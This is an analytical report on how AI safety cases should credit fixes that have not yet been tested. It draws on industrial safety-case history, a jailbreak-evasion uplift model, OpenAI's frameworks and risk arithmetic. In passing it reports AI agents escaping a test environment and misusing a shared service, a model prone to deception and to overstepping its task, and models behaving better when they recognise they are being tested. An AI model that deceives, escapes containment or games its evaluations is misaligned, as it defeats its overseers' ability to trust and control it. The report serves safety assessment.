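# How much risk reduction an untested fix should earn in an AI safety case

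## What a safety case credits and what counts as an untested fix

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and defence have written them for decades, and companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted the idea in the past few years. Much of a typical case concerns mitigations, which are measures meant to lower risk, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or a limit on who may use a model. Each mitigation earns some credit, the share of the risk that the author subtracts because of it.

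When a mitigation fails, the developer changes something, announces that the problem is fixed, and wants the safety case to show the lower risk. But the change may not have been tested yet. The question is how much of the promised reduction should count in the meantime, and what evidence should raise that amount.

### Claim, evidence and argument

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) divides a safety case into three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives novices no useful help with biological weapons. The evidence might be that twenty hired testers spent a month trying to get such help and got none. The argument has to explain why novices would fail too: the testers were more skilled, had more time, and worked on the same version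 of the system that the public will use. The last of these can easily stop being true. If the developer changes the system after the tests, the result still holds, but only for a version that the public will not use.

The practice began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Accidents did much to spread it. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts how the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in 1988, led to a public inquiry under Lord Cullen. The first of the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The Ministry of Defence followed in the 1990s. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed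 six British industries and described the regulatory approach behind the practice, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its own system meets it. Under the older approach, an operator showed that it had met a list of technical requirements. Goal-setting suits technologies that change quickly, but it also means that the operator writes the argument on which its own permission to operate depends.

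In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The original manufacturers had already completed a safety case in which they called the aircraft safe, even though they had left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, open or poorly mitigated. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled these failings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He complained of a culture of "paper safety" and of authors who tend to give the answer that the customer or designer wants.

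### Why AI developers took up the practice

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, in both company self-governance and government regulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, started a research programme on safety cases the same year.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* starts with what models can do. Models at the time lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, so a developer could test for those abilities and base its safety case on tests showing that they were missing. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show instead that its mitigations hold. Developers also approach safety differently, which favours an argument tailored to each of them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then included versions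 of the safety case idea in their plans for more capable models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now calls for a safety case whenever a model reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which it could pose severe risk without mitigations.

The method is still immature. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the institute, concede that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the discipline behind it. They object mainly that AI safety cases concentrate on release, whereas engineers in other industries keep a case current from early design until the system is retired. This matters for fixes because anyone who maintains a safety case for the life of a system has to reopen it after an incident.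 In an example from Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, a jailbreak appears on social media, and the response team goes back to the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

### How credit changes the result

One measure of a mitigation's strength is its risk reduction factor, which is the risk without the mitigation divided by the risk with it. A factor of 10 leaves a tenth of the risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the author applies all the credit.

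In an invented example, a developer estimates that its model, without safeguards, has a 10 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster. The developer adds a classifier and claims that it cuts the risk by a factor of 10. That puts the residual risk at 1 in 10,000, under the company's limit of 2 in 10,000. Then outsiders find a way past the classifier. The developer works out that the classifier had cut the risk only by a factor of 2, to 5 in 10,000. Within a day it updates the classifier and announces that the risk is again reduced by a factor of 10.

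If the safety case gives the update full credit, the risk returns to 1 in 10,000 and the model stays in service. With no credit, the risk stays at 5 in 10,000, two and a half times the limit. Half credit removes half of the claimed drop of 4 in 10,000, which leaves the risk at 3 in 10,000, still too high. The three results differ only in how far the author trusts an update that nobody has tried to defeat.

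Any risk reduction credited to the update has to be measured from 5 in 10,000, the figure that the failure revealed. An author who keeps the old figure of 1 in 10,000 has given the update full credit without arguing for it.

### Four kinds of failure and their usual fixes

In this report, a fix is a mitigation that a developer adds or changes because of an incident or a failed evaluation. Four kinds of event prompt most fixes.

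A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for nearly all such requests. Developers usually respond by updating the classifier. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives the example of an imaginary developer that adds each newly reported jailbreak to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours.

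Misuse in the field is different because a real person has already used the system for harm. The standard first step is to ban the account, but whether that stops the person depends on how hard it is to open another one.

Developers often discover failed evaluations before release, and they usually respond by retraining the model. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its task. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided not to release it. A company that withholds a model from the public needs no credit for retraining it. If OpenAI had retrained and released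 the model, a safety case would have needed some reason to believe that the deception was gone, and not just the signs of it that the tests detect.

The last type of failure is a containment failure, in which a model acts outside the computing environment meant to hold it. The fix is to close the vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such case, in which AI agents in internal training and testing had misused a shared service. In early July 2026, the company's security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, after which evaluations resumed.

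Some of these fixes are easier to check than others. An engineer can confirm in a minute that a password no longer works, but nobody can confirm from a retrained model's parameters that it has become honest.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about a fix comes in five grades, from a bare announcement to a history of real use.

| Step | What has happened | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
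|---|---|---|---|
| Announced only | The developer has described the change | Someone found a likely cause and acted on it | Whether the change has any effect |
| Replay test | Testers have repeated the original failure | That exact failure no longer occurs | Whether a slightly altered attempt succeeds |
| Variant test | Testers have tried altered forms that played no part in making the fix | The fix covers a family of similar failures | Whether a quite different approach succeeds |
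| Fresh adversarial test | Skilled testers have made a new attempt to defeat the fixed system, configured as the developer will deploy it | How much effort a capable attacker needs | What more skilled or more patient attackers would find |
| Operating record | The fixed system has run in real use, with someone watching | How often failures come to light in practice | Failures that nobody noticed and attacks that nobody has tried yet |

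A fix is untested until someone has measured its effect with a test that could have shown it failing. Announcing a fix does not meet that standard. A replay test, which repeats the example the developer built the fix around, meets it only narrowly. A failure would be strong evidence against the fix, but a pass is expected and so is only weak evidence that the fix works. A fix that passes has been tested against that one example but not against the rest of the risk in the safety case.

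How much a variant test shows depends largely on who chooses the variants, because the engineers who wrote the fix will tend to think of the alterations they have already handled.

A fresh adversarial test is much stronger evidence, but it still shows only that a search found nothing. The AI Security Institute holds that such a result deserves trust only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable, for instance that the testers were capable and had a strong incentive to succeed. In tests of the model's own conduct, the model may also recognise that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behave better than it otherwise would. This is less of a concern for jailbreak tests, which check whether the safeguards stop a human adversary.

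The operating record is the only step that deals with real conditions, and it is also the easiest to misread. A quiet record may mean that the fix works, that nobody has attacked the system, or that nobody has noticed an attack. By 8 July 2026, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuilt service, agents had found new ways to reach the internet, but the company's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. For those eleven days, anyone at OpenAI who judged the fix by the absence of alerts would have thought it a success. Even an accurate record can go out of date. Clymer and colleagues point out that safeguards may become less effective after release as the pool of attackers grows.

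### Why a fix differs from a planned mitigation

A developer can design, test and revise a planned mitigation before anyone relies on it. But a fix tends to go into a system that is already running or has a launch date, so people start to rely on it the day it goes in, before the developer has tested and revised it. A developer that updates its classifier every 24 hours cannot put each update through a month of adversarial testing.

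Engineers also design the fix around the known failure, and they may not yet know what broader problem it is an example of. OpenAI acknowledges that when its evaluations resumed in July 2026, it did not yet understand the wider implications of what the agents had done.

After an incident, the people deciding whether the fix is good enough are usually the people whose product or research is on hold. Haddon-Cave cites a list of traps by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, one of which closely fits this situation. Kelly calls it the "apologetic safety case", in which the author avoids a costly redesign by reasoning that "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Jackson raises a related objection about GPT-6.1 Astra. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but that a private company should not have made it.

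A fix does have one advantage, because its makers have seen a real failure, while the designers of the original mitigation may only have imagined some. How much this helps depends on whether the failure was isolated or one instance of a general weakness, and the developer often cannot tell which when it makes the fix.

### Three answers

No common standard settles how much credit an untested fix should get, and the problem extends beyond fixes. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. There are three possible positions on how much credit to give.

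**No credit until tested.** On this view, only measurement can establish what a fix does, so until it is tested the safety case should count the risk as if the fix did not exist. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, where they argue that companies must test models with safety measures in place to verify that the measures work. They rewrote chemistry questions as realistic dangerous requests and put them to four commercial models. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three with fewer than 15%. All four models had their developers' safeguards, so an outsider could infer little about the safeguards' strength from knowing they existed. The rule treats a careful fix the same as a token one, so it overstates the risk whenever the fix is good. It does not discourage fixes, since a developer can install one at once and claim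 credit after testing it.

**Partial credit.** Most fixes are neither certain to work nor worthless, so the safety case's author could credit a fraction of the claimed risk reduction, based on how often similar fixes have worked. Engineers who test weapons and rockets already use such fractions. For AI, a credible fraction is hard to find, and a made-up one can look as exact as a measured one. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to quantify confidence in an argument among the unsolved problems of AI safety cases.

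A developer that installs a fix and carries on as before is in effect giving the fix full credit until contrary evidence appears. Few people would defend this as a principle, but it has some merit. The engineers know their own system, a halt is expensive, and for a minor fault the harm from being wrong may be small and easy to reverse. But contrary evidence seldom turns up unless someone looks for it, and a developer that has already counted the fix as working has less reason to look.

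## How AI safety cases, company frameworks and laws count a fix today

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example safety case for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They show the whole calculation, from hours of testing to expected damage, so a reader can see where a fix enters it and work out how much the fix counts. Their method follows five steps that the UK AI Security Institute recommends for evaluating safeguards against misuse: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan how to keep checking them after release, and argue that all of this is enough.

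### Measuring the effort of getting past safeguards

The developer starts with a list of harmful requests that specialists consider typical of one route to harm. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, then tries to get the model to answer them. Testers may reword a request, split it into parts, take the list in any order and use anything a novice could find online. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model gives without safeguards). The developer plots the requests answered against the hours spent to get a "safeguard evasion cost" curve for each tester, then extrapolates from all of these curves to a single one.

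Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer leaves bans out of the main test. The system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

The testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. In the example, those people are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for succeeding and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. It also runs a public competition that pays only for results.

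### From hours to risk

Extra effort lowers the risk only if it makes people give up. To estimate how many would, the developer asks specialists how long novices tend to persist, and combines their answers with the evasion curve in an "uplift model". The risk in any given situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices persist, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient novices. The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and again for a world with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds:

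U = R(safeguarded) − R(no assistant)

The safeguards enter through the success curve:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r), taken from the evasion curve, is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. The novice reaches the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but E(r) later.

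The printed formula for the risk with no assistant appears to contain a slip. Clymer and colleagues use the success curve for the unprotected assistant, although they have just defined a separate curve for a world without an assistant and use it nowhere else in the equations. Taken literally, their formula subtracts the risk of the unprotected model from the risk of the safeguarded one, so the result could never be above zero and every model would pass. The calculation below uses the curve for no assistant.

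The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose nine in ten novices give up after 30 days and the tenth keeps going for 120. For every day of useful work, novices using the safeguarded model spend another three days evading the safeguards, so they get as far in 120 days as they would in 30 with an unprotected model.

| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 120 days | Average per attempt | Added by the assistant |
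|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.2% | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 4.6% | 4.4 points |
| Safeguards as first tested | 0% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.2 points |
| After a public universal jailbreak | 4% | 10% | 4.6% | 4.4 points |
| After a patch that restores a third of the delay | 1% | 7% | 1.6% | 1.4 points |

If the company's limit is 0.5 points, the original safeguards pass and the patched ones fail. The patch restored only a third of the delay, but it still removed 3.0 of the 4.2 points that a complete repair would have removed, because even a modest delay puts off most of these novices. The same patch would help less against more persistent novices. To decide how much credit a patch should get, a developer therefore needs to estimate how long attackers will keep trying, as well as how many hours the patch adds.

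### Where a patch enters the calculation

Patching has no term of its own in these equations. It is one of the safeguards on the developer's list, and it can lower the risk only by increasing E(r), the time an attacker spends on evasion. If nobody has attacked an installed patch, its effect on E(r) is unmeasured, so there is no basis in the model for crediting it with any risk reduction.

Clymer and colleagues do, however, have the developer test the patching process. They noticed that an ordinary red-team exercise would understate how well patching works. In real use, a novice who found a universal jailbreak might benefit from only a few answers before the next daily update removed it, but a tester with the same jailbreak could work through the entire list of requests in an afternoon. So in the test, the developer also patches as soon as a tester has obtained three answers, even if 24 hours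 have not passed.

That rule rests on an expert judgement that a novice gains nothing from a fourth answer on the same day. The judgement is reasonable if each question depends on the result of the last experiment. It is much less reasonable if the attacker can ask sixty questions on the first day and use the answers over the following month, because a patch on the second day would come too late. A developer that relies on quick patching therefore needs evidence that attackers would find it hard to stockpile answers.

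Jailbreaks may also turn up too rarely in testing to show whether patching works. For that situation, the paper proposes editing a known jailbreak into several variations and giving each one to a different tester. This variant test evaluates the process that produces patches, so a good result would lend some credit to patches that the developer has not made yet. But every variation comes from the same jailbreak, so a process that handles them all well may still do badly against an attack built on another idea.

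The developer also must not train its safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through the normal patching process. Otherwise the safeguards would become good at stopping those particular testers, and the next test would overstate their strength.

### Whether a universal jailbreak cancels the earlier test

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone who reads about it can evade the safeguards in almost no time, so the old curve no longer applies. A patch changes the system again, and nobody has measured a curve for the patched version. On this reasoning, the developer should assume the risk of the unprotected model and restore credit for the safeguards only after another test. Clymer and colleagues do not state this as a rule, but their worst-case simulation starts from the same assumption, that an assistant whose safeguards stop working behaves as if it had none.

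The reasoning is weaker when the jailbreak stays private. If a tester finds one after 200 hours and reports it only to the developer, the old curve may need only a correction, since it was always meant to include search time. Once a jailbreak is published, everyone else can use it without searching for it. Publication also violates the model's assumption that each attempt is independent of the others.

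Other parts of the system may also keep some credit. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier does not make an identity check easier to pass. Credit for account bans is more doubtful. The imaginary developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and a jailbreak that makes requests look harmless would stop the system from detecting them. The developer would then have to remove any credit for bans too, even though nobody had attacked the bans themselves.

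A developer could also reply that the original test already included patching. If its patches had stopped nineteen of twenty variations in earlier exercises, it would have some reason to expect the next patch to work. This is a fair argument for partial credit when the new jailbreak resembles the old ones. But if outsiders find a universal jailbreak after the company's testers found none, that is evidence that the testers overlooked a kind of attack, and the patching process has no record against that kind.

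The inference therefore holds for any layer that a public jailbreak has defeated, and for other layers that depend on it. In the meantime, the developer's patching record can justify some credit for the fix if the developer can show why the new attack is similar to attacks it has already handled.

### The one-month deadline

Clymer and colleagues rely mainly on a deadline to protect the public while a patch remains untested. Their safety case claims that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem. To test whether a month is short enough, they simulate a deployment in which novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. Novices already partway through keep their progress and continue at the faster pace of someone with an unprotected model. With their example settings, the risk takes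 three months to cross the threshold, which leaves the developer time to act.

The margin is smaller than it looks because the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the one month begins when the developer identifies the problem. Installing a patch does not restart the three months, so a developer that takes six weeks to notice the problem and another four to prepare a patch has about three weeks left to discover that the patch does not work.

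The safety case can hold even if the patch doesn't work, because the developer can still restrict access to the model. This depends on someone testing the patch quickly and on the company being willing to cut off users if it fails. Restricting access is also easier to verify than a change to a classifier.

The evidence for the one-month claim is thin. The safety case cites the developer's policy of correcting problems within a month, but a policy shows only what a company intends. A record of earlier repairs, with dates and test results, would be better evidence. Developers could produce similar evidence by rehearsing such responses before release, as the paper recommends. The paper also calls the month "arbitrary", a stand-in for however long a cautious developer expects to need, and describes the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. A month would be far too long for harms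 that an attacker could bring about in a few days, and the paper leaves that problem open.

### What OpenAI promises when a safeguard fails

Companies set out their rules in published frameworks. OpenAI's are instructive because the company wrote them before a serious failure of its own and then had to apply them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the public release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what standard it must meet, then record the results and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

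OpenAI ties credit to measurement before release, but it is vaguer about what happens when a safeguard fails later. If it finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It sets no deadline for the review and does not explain how much the failed safeguard counts for during the review. The review might well lead to a new test, since the advisory group can ask for one, but OpenAI does not promise one.

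This matters more because OpenAI expects to use the same safeguards for many products, with few new safeguards and little additional stress-testing for most releases. Sharing safeguards is efficient while they work, but when one fails, every report that relied on it becomes doubtful at once, and so does every report that relies on the patch.

The framework also lists possible ways to measure safeguards against malicious users. For fixing known jailbreaks, the suggested measure is "Time to patching a new known jailbreak". Speed matters, as the one-month deadline above shows, but a company could score perfectly on this measure with patches that have no effect. Other measures on the list would reveal an ineffective patch, including expert red-teaming and the number of jailbreaks found in real use. OpenAI presents the list as illustrative, so none of these measures is a fixed condition for crediting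 a patch.

OpenAI is stricter about changes to its infrastructure. Its required security practices for High-capability models include a formal process to ensure that staff have authorised, documented, tested and approved all modifications before deployment, and a way to return to the previous state. Read literally, this forbids the company from relying on an untested fix to a server or network, and most responses to a containment failure involve changing one or the other. But in ordinary engineering, testing a change often means confirming that it does what its designer intended and breaks nothing else. A fix can pass such a test and still fail against an attacker or a model that tries something the designer did not consider.

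In the same version of the framework, OpenAI shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red-teaming. A developer making the one-month claim would want evidence from both, because red-teaming shows whether the safeguards hold today, while a drill shows how quickly and how well the company can repair them after they fail.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for models at the "Critical" level, where it sees a kind of threat with no ready precedent. It promised to halt further development of these models until it had "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. A company can specify a safeguard without testing it, so this rule alone would let work resume with only a plan. A second requirement mostly prevents this, because such models must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk even during development.

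### How OpenAI's practice changed in 2026

OpenAI soon had to apply these rules. In September 2026 it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. It had already slowed its research after some of its AI agents broke out of their test environment in July and got into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Early tests of Astra had added to the concern.

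OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while engineers strengthened the research environments and red teams attacked them. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer so that staff could use smaller runs to "validate our safeguards" and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. Other work resumed case by case as it met new security requirements.

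For the largest run, this is very close to giving a fix no credit until someone has tested it. Installing the new controls was not enough to restart the run. For the other work, OpenAI explains which controls it added but not what test result allowed a project to resume. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the company tested each project's new controls against a determined attack or only confirmed that they were in place.

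OpenAI placed the burden of proof in the same way when it redesigned its monitoring. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A matching rule for fixes would keep the activity paused until a test showed that the fix worked.

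OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had called the original version obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI's announcement was milder, describing an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. The word "continuing" matters because many fixes go into systems that are already running, while most of the rules described so far apply when a company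 is about to release a model. If OpenAI adopts the requirement as worded, a developer that changes its safeguards in the middle of a training run would have to justify continuing the run.

OpenAI has been more specific about when it will tell the public about incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new procedure that lets any employee flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. The company may also issue a first notice before its investigation is complete.

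Quick disclosure helps people who maintain safety cases learn sooner that a mitigation has failed. It also tempts companies to announce the fix along with the failure. Six business days may be enough to change a classifier or close a network route, but they are seldom enough for skilled outsiders to try seriously to defeat the change. If a notice gave separate dates for installing the fix and testing it, readers could decide how much credit to give the fix. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

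### California and the European Union

Legal requirements now apply to some of these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for developers to describe how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, the company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

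Since the developer writes the argument itself, how a fix counts depends heavily on what each company has put in its own document.

OpenAI commits there not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless it implements additional measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". It also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This second commitment could be very useful after a failure. If the company had listed a public universal jailbreak among those conditions, finding one would immediately cancel the old justification, and the company would have to write a new one without anyone needing to argue about whether the failure was serious enough to reopen the case.

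The incident procedure is looser. After an incident, staff investigate its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then "takes steps to implement longer-term solutions" and may hold a retrospective "if needed". The procedure contains no instruction to test whether the solution worked, or to treat the risk as unreduced until someone has. The fix could still be tested as part of OpenAI's wider risk assessments, which use investigations of serious incidents and include evaluations of its safeguards. But the incident procedure doesn't require that assessment to happen before the company starts relying on the fix.

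OpenAI is more cautious about what its models can do. It has treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. If it applied the same caution to fixes, it would treat a failed safeguard as still broken until it could rule that out.

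## The arithmetic of a fix that may not work

None of the company frameworks or laws described so far sets a number for how much an unproven fix should count. A developer can work one out from three estimates: how much of the risk comes from the flaw, how likely the fix is to work, and how much risk it removes if it does. The result is usually much smaller than the reduction the developer has announced, because even a modest chance that the fix does nothing limits the expected reduction, however well the fix works otherwise.

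### The credit formula

Let R be the risk after the incident and before the fix. A share s of it runs through the flaw, and the rest comes from elsewhere. The fix works with probability p, in which case it removes a fraction e of the risk that runs through the flaw. If it doesn't work, assume for now that it changes nothing. The average over the two outcomes is

residual risk = R(1 − s) + R·s·[p(1 − e) + (1 − p)] = R(1 − s·p·e)

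Fixes can also work partly. The formula still holds, because p·e is then the average fraction removed across all the possibilities.

Suppose that all the risk comes from the flaw (s = 1), that a working fix would remove 99% of it (e = 0.99), and that the developer is 70% sure the fix works (p = 0.7). A developer who assumed the fix works would claim a risk reduction factor of 100. By the formula, 1 − (1 × 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.307 of the risk remains, which is a reduction factor of about 3.3. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 30% chance that the fix does nothing.

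A fix with a 70% chance of cutting risk by a factor of 100 and a 30% chance of doing nothing cuts expected risk by a factor of only about 3.3. Suppose ten companies each expect one accident per decade and install such a fix. It works at seven of them, which together now expect 0.07 accidents per decade. The other three still expect three accidents between them, so the total falls from 10 to 3.07. Averaging the factors of 100 and 1 would wrongly give about 70, because the risks have to be averaged, not the factors.

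If a fix has probability p of working, it can justify dividing the estimated risk by at most 1/(1 − p), even if it would remove the whole risk if it worked. A tenfold reduction therefore requires at least 90% confidence that the fix works, and a hundredfold reduction requires at least 99%.

| Confidence that the fix works (p) | Ceiling, 1/(1 − p) | Factor if s = 1, e = 0.99 | Factor if s = 0.5, e = 0.99 |
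|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 100% | none | 100 | 2.0 |

A developer who is 70% confident that a fix works gains almost nothing by making it stronger. Raising e from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the risk reduction factor only from 3.26 to 3.33. With e still at 0.99, evidence that raises p from 70% to 90% increases the factor to 9.2.

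The last column shows how much the reduction factor depends on s. If half the risk comes from elsewhere, the factor at 70% confidence drops to about 1.5, and no fix to this flaw can more than halve the total risk. Developers can easily overestimate s, because attackers who find one route closed may take another. s is the share of risk that would disappear if the flaw did, which may be much less than the share of past attacks that used it.

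The formula also applies to the hypothetical developer whose classifier failed. Its risk stood at 5 in 10,000, and it claimed that an update would cut this by 80%, to 1 in 10,000. At 70% confidence in the update, the residual risk is 2.2 in 10,000, just over the company's limit of 2. The developer would need at least 75% confidence to keep the model in service.

All of this assumes that a failed fix does no harm. If there is also a 5% chance that the fix triples the risk it was meant to remove, the factor of 3.3 falls to 2.5.

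### The incident also raises the starting risk

An incident is evidence about the system as well as a reason to change it. A developer who thought a serious failure was unlikely, and then had one, should usually raise their estimate of the chance of another. R has to include that increase.

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express beliefs about how often something happens, because it can be treated as an imaginary record of events and years. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a serious containment failure at 1% a year, and gives that estimate the same weight as a record of 0.5 events in 50 years. Risk analysts use half an event when they know an average rate and little else. If a failure then occurs within a year, the record becomes 1.5 events in 51 years, and the estimate rises to about 2.9% a year.

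| What the developer counts | Estimated risk per year |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1% |
| After one incident in one year | 2.9% |
| After the incident, with the fix credited at 3.3 | 0.9% |
| After the incident, with the fix credited at 100 | 0.03% |
| Original estimate, with the fix credited at 100 | 0.01% |

The fix only brings the estimate back to about where it began. A developer who keeps the old 1% and also gives the fix full credit gets a figure about ninety times too low. Waiting is no substitute for testing the fix, because if the fix gets no credit, it would take another 99 years without an incident to bring the estimate back to 1%.

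Even 0.9% may be too low, since it assumes that all the risk comes from the flaw. Of the 1.5 events in the combined record, only one is the actual incident. The other half-event represents everything the developer was worried about beforehand. If the fix deals only with the flaw behind the incident, s is two-thirds and the estimate is 1.6%. A perfect fix, with p and e both equal to 1, would lower it to 0.98%, which is about as safe as the developer believed the system was before the incident. Engineers who test weapons and rockets discount past failures in a similar way, using fix effectiveness factors.

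How much the estimate jumps depends on how much evidence supported the original one. If the 1% had been based on the equivalent of 5 events in 500 years, one incident would raise it only to 1.2%. If it had been based on the equivalent of 0.05 events in 5 years, one incident would raise it to 17.5%. AI developers have short records and change their systems often, so an incident should generally move their estimates more.

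### Testing again after a failure

Nuclear engineers met this problem in the 1990s while assessing the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The target was fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. The utility had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and 4,602 in a row without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software met the target. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to remove the fault and then decide how long the next test should be.

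One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that this can be too lenient. It ignores every success before the failure, which is cautious, but it also ignores the failure itself. A failure early in the test suggests poor software, so the next test should be harder. They also point out that any system, however bad, will eventually pass if its owner can keep repeating the same test.

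They worked out two rules. One keeps the original target of 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The other requires a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands, which initially takes the same 4,602 successes.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further successes needed for the failure-rate target | Further successes needed for the prediction target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
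| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

A late failure makes the next test shorter than the original under the failure-rate target, but the next test is always longer under the prediction target. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction target because someone can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 without knowing how bad the software is in the remaining 1% of cases, and a prediction has to take those cases into account.

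Their calculations give no credit for the repair, even if it is perfect. They assume that the true failure rate stays the same throughout, arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to it. The little evidence they had suggested that the contributions of individual software faults vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. In the credit formula, an engineer may be certain that p and e are both 1 without knowing whether s is 0.5 or 0.0005.

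This is a strong argument against crediting a fix just because the known fault is gone. It is weaker where an investigator can estimate s, for instance from logs showing that most misuse went through a single route. Littlewood and Wright concede that their method is not cautious enough in another respect, because it ignores the possibility that a bad fix makes the system much worse. The method also assumes that test demands are independent and typical of real use. That assumption is reasonable for reactor emergencies, but people who try to jailbreak a model choose their requests to make it fail.

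### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

Bayesian statistics normally requires an assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate before seeing any test results, which few people can do honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands". The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with those statements.

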